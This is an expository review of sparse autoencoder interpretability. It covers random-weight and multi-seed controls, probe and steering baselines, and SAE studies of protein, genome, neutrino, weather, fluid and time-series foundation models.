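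One test did not distinguish even a fully random decoder from a trained one. When the researchers used the single best latent to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic, accuracy was 0.70 with either decoder at the same sparsity, and 0.65 with a random encoder. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance, so a good latent for one concept is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

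The same researchers also tested whether SAEs recover features that are known in advance. They generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the three other designs 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. However, the features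 in this experiment were independent of each other, unlike those in language.

### Different random starts

If an SAE uncovers a fixed set of features, retraining it from different random weights should produce the same latents in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 45 degrees) in each.

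By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The proportion of shared latents was lower for larger SAEs and rose with longer training.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description has an accuracy of about 0.87. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seems to respond to one or a few characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the model's features.

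Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent figure, because the model, layer and dictionary size all differ and Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare encoder directions. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With 10 billion training tokens instead of one billion, about 8 per cent were still unstable.

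Stable latents matter more to the model than unstable ones. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compare their effects fairly. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

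Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good descriptions. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which interpretability scores did not do.

Stability depends on the type of SAE as well:

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
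|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The most stable design may not be the most accurate, because the same error can occur in every run. Absorption is one such error, since it follows from the training objective and can appear with any random initialization. In the experiments with known features, TopK recovered far more of those features than BatchTopK, but the two are almost equally stable on GPT-2, so it is unclear how far those experiments apply to real models.

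### Subspaces that recur when directions do not

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of the activations. For example, suppose the activations contain a plane in which every direction is equally common. One SAE could cover it with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane using at most two latents. The nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared. Only the plane, which both sets span, is then a reproducible finding about the activations.

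To test this in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of variation among the unstable latents of one SAE and measured how well these directions accounted for the unstable latents of another. They fitted the second SAE's latents almost as well as the first's. The effective dimension of the unstable latents, a measure of how many directions they spread over, was 59 to 65 per cent of the model's dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. This suggests that the SAEs share a large subspace more than a few planes.

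The researchers also built an artificial case in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the features were real and the plane was the same in every run. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it applies to every unstable latent in GPT-2. Circles such as the one for days of the week are natural candidates for this kind of instability, since an SAE can divide them into pieces in many ways.

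Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several independent SAE runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### Less data, similar scores

An SAE can perform well long before its latents stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The middle columns show how far the SAEs trained on less data fell short of the reference on average, on scales from 0 to 1. The last column uses Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

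| Training tokens | Shortfall in loss recovered | Shortfall in description score | Latents shared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 0.032 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 0.008 | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 0.003 | 28.9% |

The SAE trained on 1 per cent of the data did nearly as well on these two measures but shared almost none of its latents with the reference. Agreement was higher for ReLU SAEs, at 28 to 47 per cent, and was still rising at 50 million tokens in both designs. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that small datasets are often enough for reconstruction, but that anyone making a claim about an individual latent should check whether that latent is reproducible.

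These figures compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, but the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same position in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. If the SAEs did share starting weights, agreement between fully independent runs could be even lower. Shared starting weights have complicated earlier comparisons too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, and they think another group's success in matching those SAEs' latents across layers probably depended on this.

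### Simpler ways to detect and steer

Even a reproducible latent may be no better than a simpler method, such as a linear probe trained directly on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve such probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, working mainly with Gemma-2-9B, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the activations.

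The researchers chose the best method for each task using validation data, because choosing with the test data would favour whichever side had more attempts. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

SAEs might help more in difficult conditions, where a few meaningful latents could guard against overfitting. The researchers tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, and sets in which one class made up as little as 5 per cent. SAE probes did better on up to 40 datasets in these settings but gave no average improvement. Plain logistic regression did better than a single SAE probe when the training data contained wrong labels, and on eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts. The descriptions of the SAE's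 latents did help to explain some failures. One probe for the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight latents improved the probe's results on altered texts by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This removes one argument for SAEs, that success on practical tasks would show that they had found the model's own concepts. It doesn't show that the latents are artefacts, because a linear probe with labels can be fitted to find the one direction that best separates the classes, while an SAE has to describe all activations without information about the task.

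Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for steering in *AxBench*. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of public SAE latents. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples written or collected with language models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

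Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning the model. Latents did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting the concepts. Because the concepts came from SAE descriptions, each had a latent meant to represent it, but a wrong description counted against the SAE.

The ranking is not settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same benchmark on Gemma-2-9B, with data from several Stack Exchange forums, and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. In the LLaVA experiments, latents roughly matched difference-in-means and did less damage to the rest of the answer. Steering results therefore depend on the concepts, how researchers choose the latents and how much weight they give to side effects.

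### Discovering unknown concepts

These comparisons all start with a concept that the researchers have already named. *Position* (2025), subtitled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argues that such comparisons miss the main use of SAEs. A probe needs someone to choose a concept first, while an SAE can produce concepts that nobody thought to label. Someone checking a model for bias, for example, could look for unexpected properties that influence its decisions, and a medical researcher could look for unknown patterns that predict a patient's health.

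The argument is sound for probing and steering, but simpler methods can compete on discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find misleading correlations and errors in datasets, and later obtained similar results without SAEs. Differences between random starts also matter more for discovery, because a single SAE may lack an interpretable latent that another would have learned.

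How serious this is depends on what the researcher wants to discover. If a latent suggests a new predictor of disease, researchers can test it on new patients, and it matters little whether the language model used it or whether a random network would also have revealed it. A claim about how the model makes its decisions can't be checked independently in this way, so it requires evidence that the latent is more than a property of the input and that changing it changes the output.

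### Controls for new kinds of data

A claim that SAEs find monosemantic features in a model for another type of data should therefore come with four controls:

- A model with random weights, with the same architecture, input and SAE settings. Its weights should have the same mean and spread as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that models randomised in this way resembled the trained models more closely than models before training did. They suspect that the scale of the weights is the reason. This matters for time series too, since a random network can pass on simple properties such as the level of a signal.
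- The model's raw neurons, rated in the same way as the latents. They should come from a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry, since the coordinates of a residual stream are an easy opponent. Comparing the best of 50,000 latents with the best of 800 neurons would also favour the SAE.
- Several SAEs trained from different random starts, with the share of latents that return and the matching rule. If single directions do not return, the researchers can test whether the subspace does.
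- A simple baseline for whatever the latents are supposed to be good for, such as a linear probe for detecting a property or difference-in-means for steering, trained on the same examples.

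## Proteins, genomes, sound and physical measurements

Protein and genome models process sequences of symbols, much as language models do. Models of weather, fluids and particle detectors work mainly with measured or simulated numbers. In several of these fields, specialists have catalogued where known structures or events occur, so researchers can check a latent against the catalogue instead of relying on a language model's description.

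### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to fill in hidden ones. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model with 320 numbers per activation. Each SAE had 10,240 latents, an expansion factor of 32.

The labels came from Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains (long stretches with a common role) on individual proteins. Simon and Zou tested 433 of these concepts, but they had to change the usual measure of sensitivity. One latent, for example, is active only at two fixed positions in a type of domain hundreds of amino acids long. All of its activations fall inside these domains, but its sensitivity per amino acid is only 0.011. They therefore counted a domain as found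 if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raises this latent's sensitivity to 1. A latent matched a concept if its F1 score, calculated this way, was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 for the latents.) Each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the shares that matched are closer, at about 25 per cent of latents and 14 per cent of neurons. A better comparison is the number of different concepts covered, which was up to 143 for the latents and 15 for the neurons. However, the "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which are a weak baseline.

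The control with random weights gave a clearer result. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs. None of the new latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. Heap and colleagues found similar single-token latents in language models with random weights. Matches to Swiss-Prot concepts distinguish the trained model from the random one because an amino acid's type does not reveal whether it belongs to a binding site.

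The catalogue is incomplete, and fewer than 20 per cent of latents across the layers matched anything in it. Some activations that looked like errors were due to missing labels. For example, one latent that marks a fixed position in a motif called the Nudix box was active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif, but another database, InterPro, does. For latents without a match, Simon and Zou used automated interpretation. Across 1,200 randomly chosen latents, the median correlation between predicted and true peak activity in a protein was 0.72.

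The researchers tested for causal effects using collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. Steering three latents for this pattern at a single glycine raised the probability ESM-2 gave to glycine at a masked position three places later. Steering latents for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the steered position. The effect fits the concept, but the researchers tested only one pattern, which they chose because its effects are easy to measure. They did not compare SAEs trained from different random initializations or test a linear probe.

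Researchers have since applied SAEs to much larger models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The SAE's latent values are public for 6.8 billion proteins.

### Genomes

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, reads DNA one base at a time, in sequences of up to a million bases. DNA has only four bases, so a latent that responds to a single base would be of little interest. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company chose this layer because its latents looked the most interesting on first inspection, so the results may not be typical of the model.

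Some latents match genome annotations for coding sequences, transfer RNA or the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Others respond to DNA that encodes a particular protein shape, such as a helix. Goodfire describes steering as promising but at an early stage, and considerably more complex than in a language model.

The latent with the most thorough independent test responds to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. In *E. coli*, it was active on known prophages and on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of mostly viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences. It stayed active when the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. But the latent may also respond to whatever follows a CRISPR repeat, which would make it less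 specific to viral DNA than its name suggests.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested this latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to other regions. After smoothing and filtering, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a specialised tool, scored about 0.79. The latent did fairly well given that the SAE was trained without labels, but the earlier *E. coli* example was a favourable one.

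A control with random weights would be useful here because a random network can preserve much of the relevant information. In the same benchmark, Lindsey and colleagues trained classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA, and one genome model scored 0.58 with random weights and 0.95 with trained ones. Goodfire does not report training an SAE on a version of Evo 2 with random weights.

### Neutrinos

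IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice whose sensors record flashes of light from particles that neutrinos produce. Each event is a list of pulses, and each pulse has a sensor number, an arrival time, a charge (a measure of brightness) and a flag that marks whether the detector failed to record it fully, since such pulses are more likely to be noise. The input is partly symbolic and partly continuous. PolarBERT, a transformer trained on these events, summarises each one in 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses those numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from.

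In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries, using simulated events. They had no catalogue of named structures, so they used measured quantities to define concepts such as "clean" events, which have few flagged pulses. Their tests were stricter than most, because they looked for candidate latents in one set of events and tested them on another. They then compared events with similar pulse counts, charges and directions to check that a latent was not just tracking one of those quantities.

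Most latents matched none of the concepts, and only three in the final layer passed. The best responds to bright, clean events. Its activation was higher for a bright, clean event than for a dim, noisy one in 91 per cent of pairs, or 79 per cent after the strictest matching. Of the other two, one responds to clean events and the other to noisy ones. An SAE on layer 2 also had a latent for depth in the ice, which scored 98 per cent.

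Across four SAEs trained from different random starts, a version of the bright-event latent appeared in all four and passed the tests in three. The noisy-event latent passed in only one. Linear probes could partly recover whether an event was elongated or compact, but no latent passed the tests for this. The activations therefore contained some information that the SAE did not capture in any single latent.

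In the causal tests, removing the bright-event latent changed the error of the direction head by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated latent. Replacing the whole summary with its average moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second small network on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the same latent raised the predicted error by more than a third on average, and this held for all four SAEs. Whether a latent affects the output can therefore depend on which output researchers measure. The increase in predicted error is also partly expected, since clean, bright events are easier to reconstruct.

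Conversely, one latent failed the specificity tests, but removing it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees. Setting it too high was also harmful, so the latent seems to keep the activation in its normal range rather than represent a particular concept.

### Weather and fluids

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, receives two states of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. It represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points, with 512 numbers for each. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a TopK SAE on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers, with 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at each point.

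Many latents had daily or yearly cycles, but so did those of an SAE trained on GraphCast with random weights. The cycles by themselves therefore reflect the data. In a visual comparison, the trained model's most active latents followed weather patterns more closely, while the random model's mostly marked fixed regions. Two of the trained model's latents tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's variables. The researchers suggest that GraphCast infers the extent of the ice, but they show only a correlation, and many other things in the polar regions change with the seasons. Some latents just marked the structure of GraphCast's internal grid.

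The evidence is stronger for tropical cyclones, because people have marked their locations on historical weather maps. The best latent was far more specific to cyclones than the best neuron, with F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.01 for detecting cyclone points. A score of 0.01 can still be well above chance, although MacMillan and Ouellette call the neuron's result essentially random. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a neuron active on 90 per cent of cyclone points and 2 per cent of other points would also score about 0.01.

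The researchers tested the latent's effect by multiplying its value by a constant at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Higher values made the predicted storm stronger and lower values made it weaker. The storm's path stayed roughly the same when the value changed by up to 10 per cent either way or was halved. For moderate changes, wind and pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires around a hurricane. Increasing the value by 50 per cent produced a runaway, unphysical storm. This is one of the most convincing causal tests outside language, because the researchers could check the output against physical laws as well as against the latent's name.

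Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined how far this result depends on the training run. They trained five SAEs from different random starts for each layer and compared them with records of 205 cyclones. In layer 8, the best latent's median F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across runs. Its lead over the next latent was 0.31 in the best run (0.51 against 0.20) but only 0.03 in another. Even the best latent was only weakly sensitive to Hurricane Dorian at the beginning and end of the storm.

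The cyclones' properties were also spread over many latents. The researchers calculated that the same spread would come from about 19 equally good latents for position, 60 for the pattern of air pressure and 703 for intensity. They argue that this organisation is more reproducible than any single latent. But their comparison between runs covers only the top four latents of each SAE, and the runs agree only loosely for air pressure, where the result varied from 1.2 to 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4.

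They also found that in GraphCast's deeper layers, the latent that best matched a cyclone's current position matched its position six hours later even more closely. This is stronger evidence that the latents reflect GraphCast's own computation. If the network only passed on its input, the latent would probably match the current position more closely.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) reached much less definite results for fluids in *Sparse probes and murky physics*. They trained a TopK SAE with 22,528 latents on one of the middle layers of Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. They used simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form vortices.

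The researchers had no catalogue showing which vortex or boundary each latent should match, so they ranked the latents by how well their total activity followed the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is rotating. The best had a rank correlation of 0.85. They estimated a chance threshold of 0.30 by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. The paper gives two figures for the share of latents above this threshold, 6 and 10 per cent, and either amounts to more than a thousand latents. The threshold is probably too low, because shuffling removes the gradual trend in enstrophy. Any latent whose activity rises or falls steadily during a simulation can correlate with that trend, whatever it responds to.

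Some latents marked similar regions early in two simulations with different viscosities, but these patterns broke up as the flow developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether Walrus, the SAE or their way of ranking the latents caused this. They did not change any latents to test their effects.

### Symbols, numbers and catalogues

The models differ in their input and available labels. The last four columns show which of the four controls the published studies describe.

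| Model | Input | Source of labels | Random weights | Neurons | Several seeds | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Symbols | Protein database | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evo 2 | Symbols | Genome annotations | No | No | No | Yes |
| PolarBERT | Mixed | Measured quantities and simulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GraphCast | Continuous | Cyclone records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
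| Walrus | Continuous | Enstrophy only | No | No | No | No |

Models with continuous input can have specific latents with sensible effects, since GraphCast has at least one. The contrast with Walrus suggests that a catalogue of events matters a great deal for finding them. Both SAEs had an expansion factor of 8 and 32 active latents per position, but only the GraphCast researchers could look up where the events of interest were. A catalogue lets researchers find monosemantic latents but doesn't make latents more monosemantic, so Walrus may have good ones that nobody has identified. The two models differ in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the catalogue.

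Labels are most useful when they are independent of simple properties of the input. Total charge and enstrophy can be calculated directly from the data, and a random network might preserve them. Sound would be a good test because phonetic transcripts and musical scores provide such labels, dividing a continuous recording into known categories. A latent that followed one speech sound across many speakers would be better evidence of learning than one that followed loudness.

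Catalogues also tend to list things with clear boundaries, such as cyclones and binding sites. SAEs seem less suited to quantities that vary by degrees. Cyclone intensity was spread over hundreds of latents, and in PolarBERT hundreds of latents varied with the share of flagged pulses, though only three passed the tests. SAEs similarly divide calendar years among many latents in language models. Tolooshams and colleagues argue that a single number per latent is also a poor fit for physical fields, although their own experiments use images.

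The evidence for continuous data is therefore promising for rare, localised events and weak for gradual changes. It comes from three models, and only one of them has an independent record of events to check the features against. The best causal test covers one latent for one kind of storm.

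## What transfer to numerical sequences would require

GraphCast and PolarBERT each handle one kind of measurement, but developers pretrain time-series foundation models on sequences from many fields, such as energy, retail and web traffic, so that the models can forecast new sequences without retraining. Most are transformers, so researchers can train SAEs on their activations much as they do with language models. Whether the latents would be monosemantic depends on how a model turns numbers into vectors, what counts as one pattern in a series, and whether several assumptions hold, which researchers can check without an SAE.

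### Bins and patches

Amazon's Chronos is the closest to a language model. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) took the design of T5, a text model, changed little except the vocabulary, and trained it from scratch on about 890,000 series. The resulting model, Chronos-T5, takes up to 512 past values, called the context, divides them by their average absolute value, s, and sorts the results into bins of equal width between −15 and 15. Each bin is a token. Two of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary mark padding and the end of a sequence, leaving 4,094 for numbers. The model then predicts the next token, and its training loss penalises predicting a bin close to the correct one as much as predicting a distant one.

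*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) points out that with B bins, neighbouring values are 30s/(B − 1) apart in the original units. For Chronos-T5 this is about 0.0073s. If a shop sells 200 items a day on average, a bin is about 1.5 items wide, which is fine enough for most purposes. But for a sensor whose readings vary between 1,000 and 1,003, a bin is about 7 units wide, so the whole series falls into one or two tokens. The sensor's pattern therefore never reaches the model, and no latent could represent it.

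Most other models use patches, which are short stretches of consecutive values. MOMENT, a general-purpose model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a series, divides 512 values into 64 patches of eight. PatchTST, a forecasting transformer trained separately on each dataset, also uses patches, as does Amazon's newer model, described in *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025). This model subtracts the mean of the context, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.88, and a value 100 standard deviations above it becomes only 5.3. A small network then converts each patch, along with the time position of each value and a marker for missing values, into an activation.

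The input scheme affects what a latent can respond to. In a patch model, even the first activation represents a short shape, such as a rise or a spike. In Chronos-T5, the first activation represents a single number, so the model can represent a shape only by attending to earlier positions.

### What counts as one pattern

Whether a rising stretch of numbers is a trend or part of a cycle depends on how much of the series one sees, whereas Arabic script is Arabic script regardless of the surrounding text. In hourly temperature data, one of MOMENT's patches covers eight hours and may contain only the rise from dawn to afternoon, which looks like a trend. The full context covers three weeks, in which the same rise is part of a daily cycle. With daily data, the context covers about 17 months, and a rise that lasts all spring is part of a yearly cycle. Chronos-T5 cannot use the calendar to tell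 these cases apart, because it receives neither dates nor the time between measurements. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the meaning of a time series depends on its scale and on physical time, whereas text consists of discrete symbols with explicit meanings.

Normalisation removes other concepts altogether. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both 1, 2, 3 and 101, 102, 103 into −1.22, 0, 1.22, so their level is lost. Chronos-T5's scaling keeps these two series distinct, as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 0.99, 1, 1.01, but gives 1, 2, 3 and 100, 200, 300 the same tokens. A latent for high values can therefore only represent values that are high relative to the rest of their series.

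Researchers can define a concept with a formula. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) does this for Toto, a model for data from computer-system monitoring. It defines burstiness as the largest deviation from the context's median within one patch, divided by a measure of the context's spread. This definition lets researchers calculate specificity and sensitivity exactly, but the results depend on the lengths of the patch and the context. Changing either length could reclassify a burst as ordinary variation.

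### The transfer argument

The case for expecting monosemantic features in these models has five premises:

1. Activations are sparse sums of feature directions.
2. There are more features than dimensions.
3. The directions match patterns that people can name.
4. The directions affect the forecasts.
5. The model learned them.

If there were fewer features than dimensions, an SAE might still find them, but so might simpler methods such as independent component analysis. Without the last two premises, the latents would describe the data but explain little about the model.

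### Sparse sums of directions

The most direct evidence for additivity comes from Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*. They generated series with one property each, such as a trend or a sudden change of level, and series that combined two. In most layers of Chronos, the sum of the activations for the two single-property series had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation for the combined series. The main exception was a mixture of waves combined with a change of level.

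The same researchers also trained linear probes on the simple series to predict a property's value, such as the slope of a trend. These probes did worse on the combined series, which the researchers take as a sign of interference between concepts. The two results are compatible, because a cosine compares whole vectors, while a probe uses one direction. Suppose every activation has a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two activations with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine of about 0.99, even though a probe may depend only on the individual part. Normalisation may also contribute to the probes' errors. When a trend and an unrelated wave of equal variance are added and the sum is divided by its standard deviation, each shrinks to 71 per cent of its original size.

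Neither experiment tests sparsity, and there is reason to doubt that the features of numerical sequences are sparse. Most tokens of text have nothing to do with DNA or the Golden Gate Bridge, but almost every stretch of a series has some slope, some noise and some dependence on earlier values. If such properties are features, they are nearly always active, and superposition works worst for features like that. Spikes, outages and holidays are better candidates because they are rare. *When, Not How Much* (2026) reports that linear probes on the activations of forecasting models predicted rare events better than logistic regression on the raw values, with a clear lead in 22 of 30 comparisons. The models therefore represent something about rare events, but this result does not show that each kind of event has its own direction.

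### More features than dimensions

Time-series models seem to use much less of their activation space than language models do, at least near the input. In *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) passed thousands of waves, exponential curves and noise samples through the input layers of several models and counted the directions along which the resulting vectors varied appreciably. They found far fewer than for a text model processing a Dickens novel. This is unsurprising in a patch model. Chronos-Bolt, an earlier patch-based version of Chronos, turns 16 values into 768, and a smooth function of 16 numbers cannot easily fill 768 dimensions. The number of directions grows in deeper layers, as attention and nonlinear functions mix the activations.

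Yu and colleagues also approximated the attention matrices of Chronos with simpler ones about 24 per cent of the size. Chronos's forecasting errors rose by 0.5 to 5 per cent, depending on the measure and the datasets. The same compression raised the prediction loss of a T5 text model by 65 per cent.

These results weaken the usual reason for expecting superposition, because a model with hundreds of nearly unused dimensions could use them to keep its features from overlapping. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) makes a similar argument for small forecasting models, noting that even the linear model DLinear remains competitive. A shortage of dimensions is more plausible in deep layers of large models trained on many kinds of series, but none of this evidence establishes it there. The results also don't rule out superposition, because they measure how many dimensions are in use and not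 how many features there are. The three features in the triangle would still overlap if their plane were part of a space with 768 dimensions, and such a measurement would find only two dimensions in use.

### Nameable directions

Linear probes find many familiar properties. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, generated straight lines and sine waves and trained a linear classifier on each layer and patch of MOMENT's largest version. The two classes became easy to separate in particular layers. The classifiers needed patches from the whole series to distinguish waves from lines, but the first and last patches were enough to distinguish rising from falling lines. The researchers found no particular place where MOMENT distinguishes large from small amplitudes, perhaps because it normalises its input.

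Pandey and colleagues probed Chronos and MOMENT for the parameters of seven kinds of series. The easiest to recover were the slope of a trend, the size of a change in level, and the coefficient of a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise. Most could be recovered by the second layer. Changes in variance were easier to recover from deeper layers. Mixtures of frequencies, and waves that speed up and slow down, were the hardest to recover in both models.

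*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extended this to nine models, including Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 3. It compared each probe with a reference estimator that was given the equation that generated the series and all its other parameters. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values was more than 95 per cent of the reference's.

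Some of this evidence is not very informative about the models. A linear probe could compute the slope of the best-fitting line through a window directly from the raw input, because the slope is a weighted sum of the window's values with fixed weights. The coefficient that links each value to the previous one is not such a sum, so recovering it is more informative.

A probe also finds a direction for whatever concept the researcher chose, whether or not the model represents that concept as a unit. The properties that probes recover best, such as slope, vary continuously. An SAE latent cannot be negative, so rising and falling trends need at least two latents, and the SAE may well use many more, as an SAE does for cyclone intensity in GraphCast. Linear probes can therefore succeed even if the SAE has no single latent for trend.

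### Effects on forecasts

Wiliński and colleagues also steered MOMENT and Chronos. In every layer, they subtracted the median activations for straight lines from those for sine waves and added the difference to the model's activations for a constant series. This made the output periodic. Adding a similar difference for trends made the output rise, and adding a mixture of the two differences produced a rising wave. They had to change the activations at every position, because changing one position was not enough. The same method made normal beats look abnormal in heartbeat recordings. *EIDOS* (2026) describes similar interventions on a newer model, with trends in weather data and cycles in solar data.

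These experiments show that activations control the output, but they are not a very demanding test of single directions. For MOMENT, the researchers took the activation of a constant series and added the full difference between the activations of a typical wave and a typical line. The result is roughly the activation of a typical wave. They did this throughout the network, so it is unsurprising that the output became periodic.

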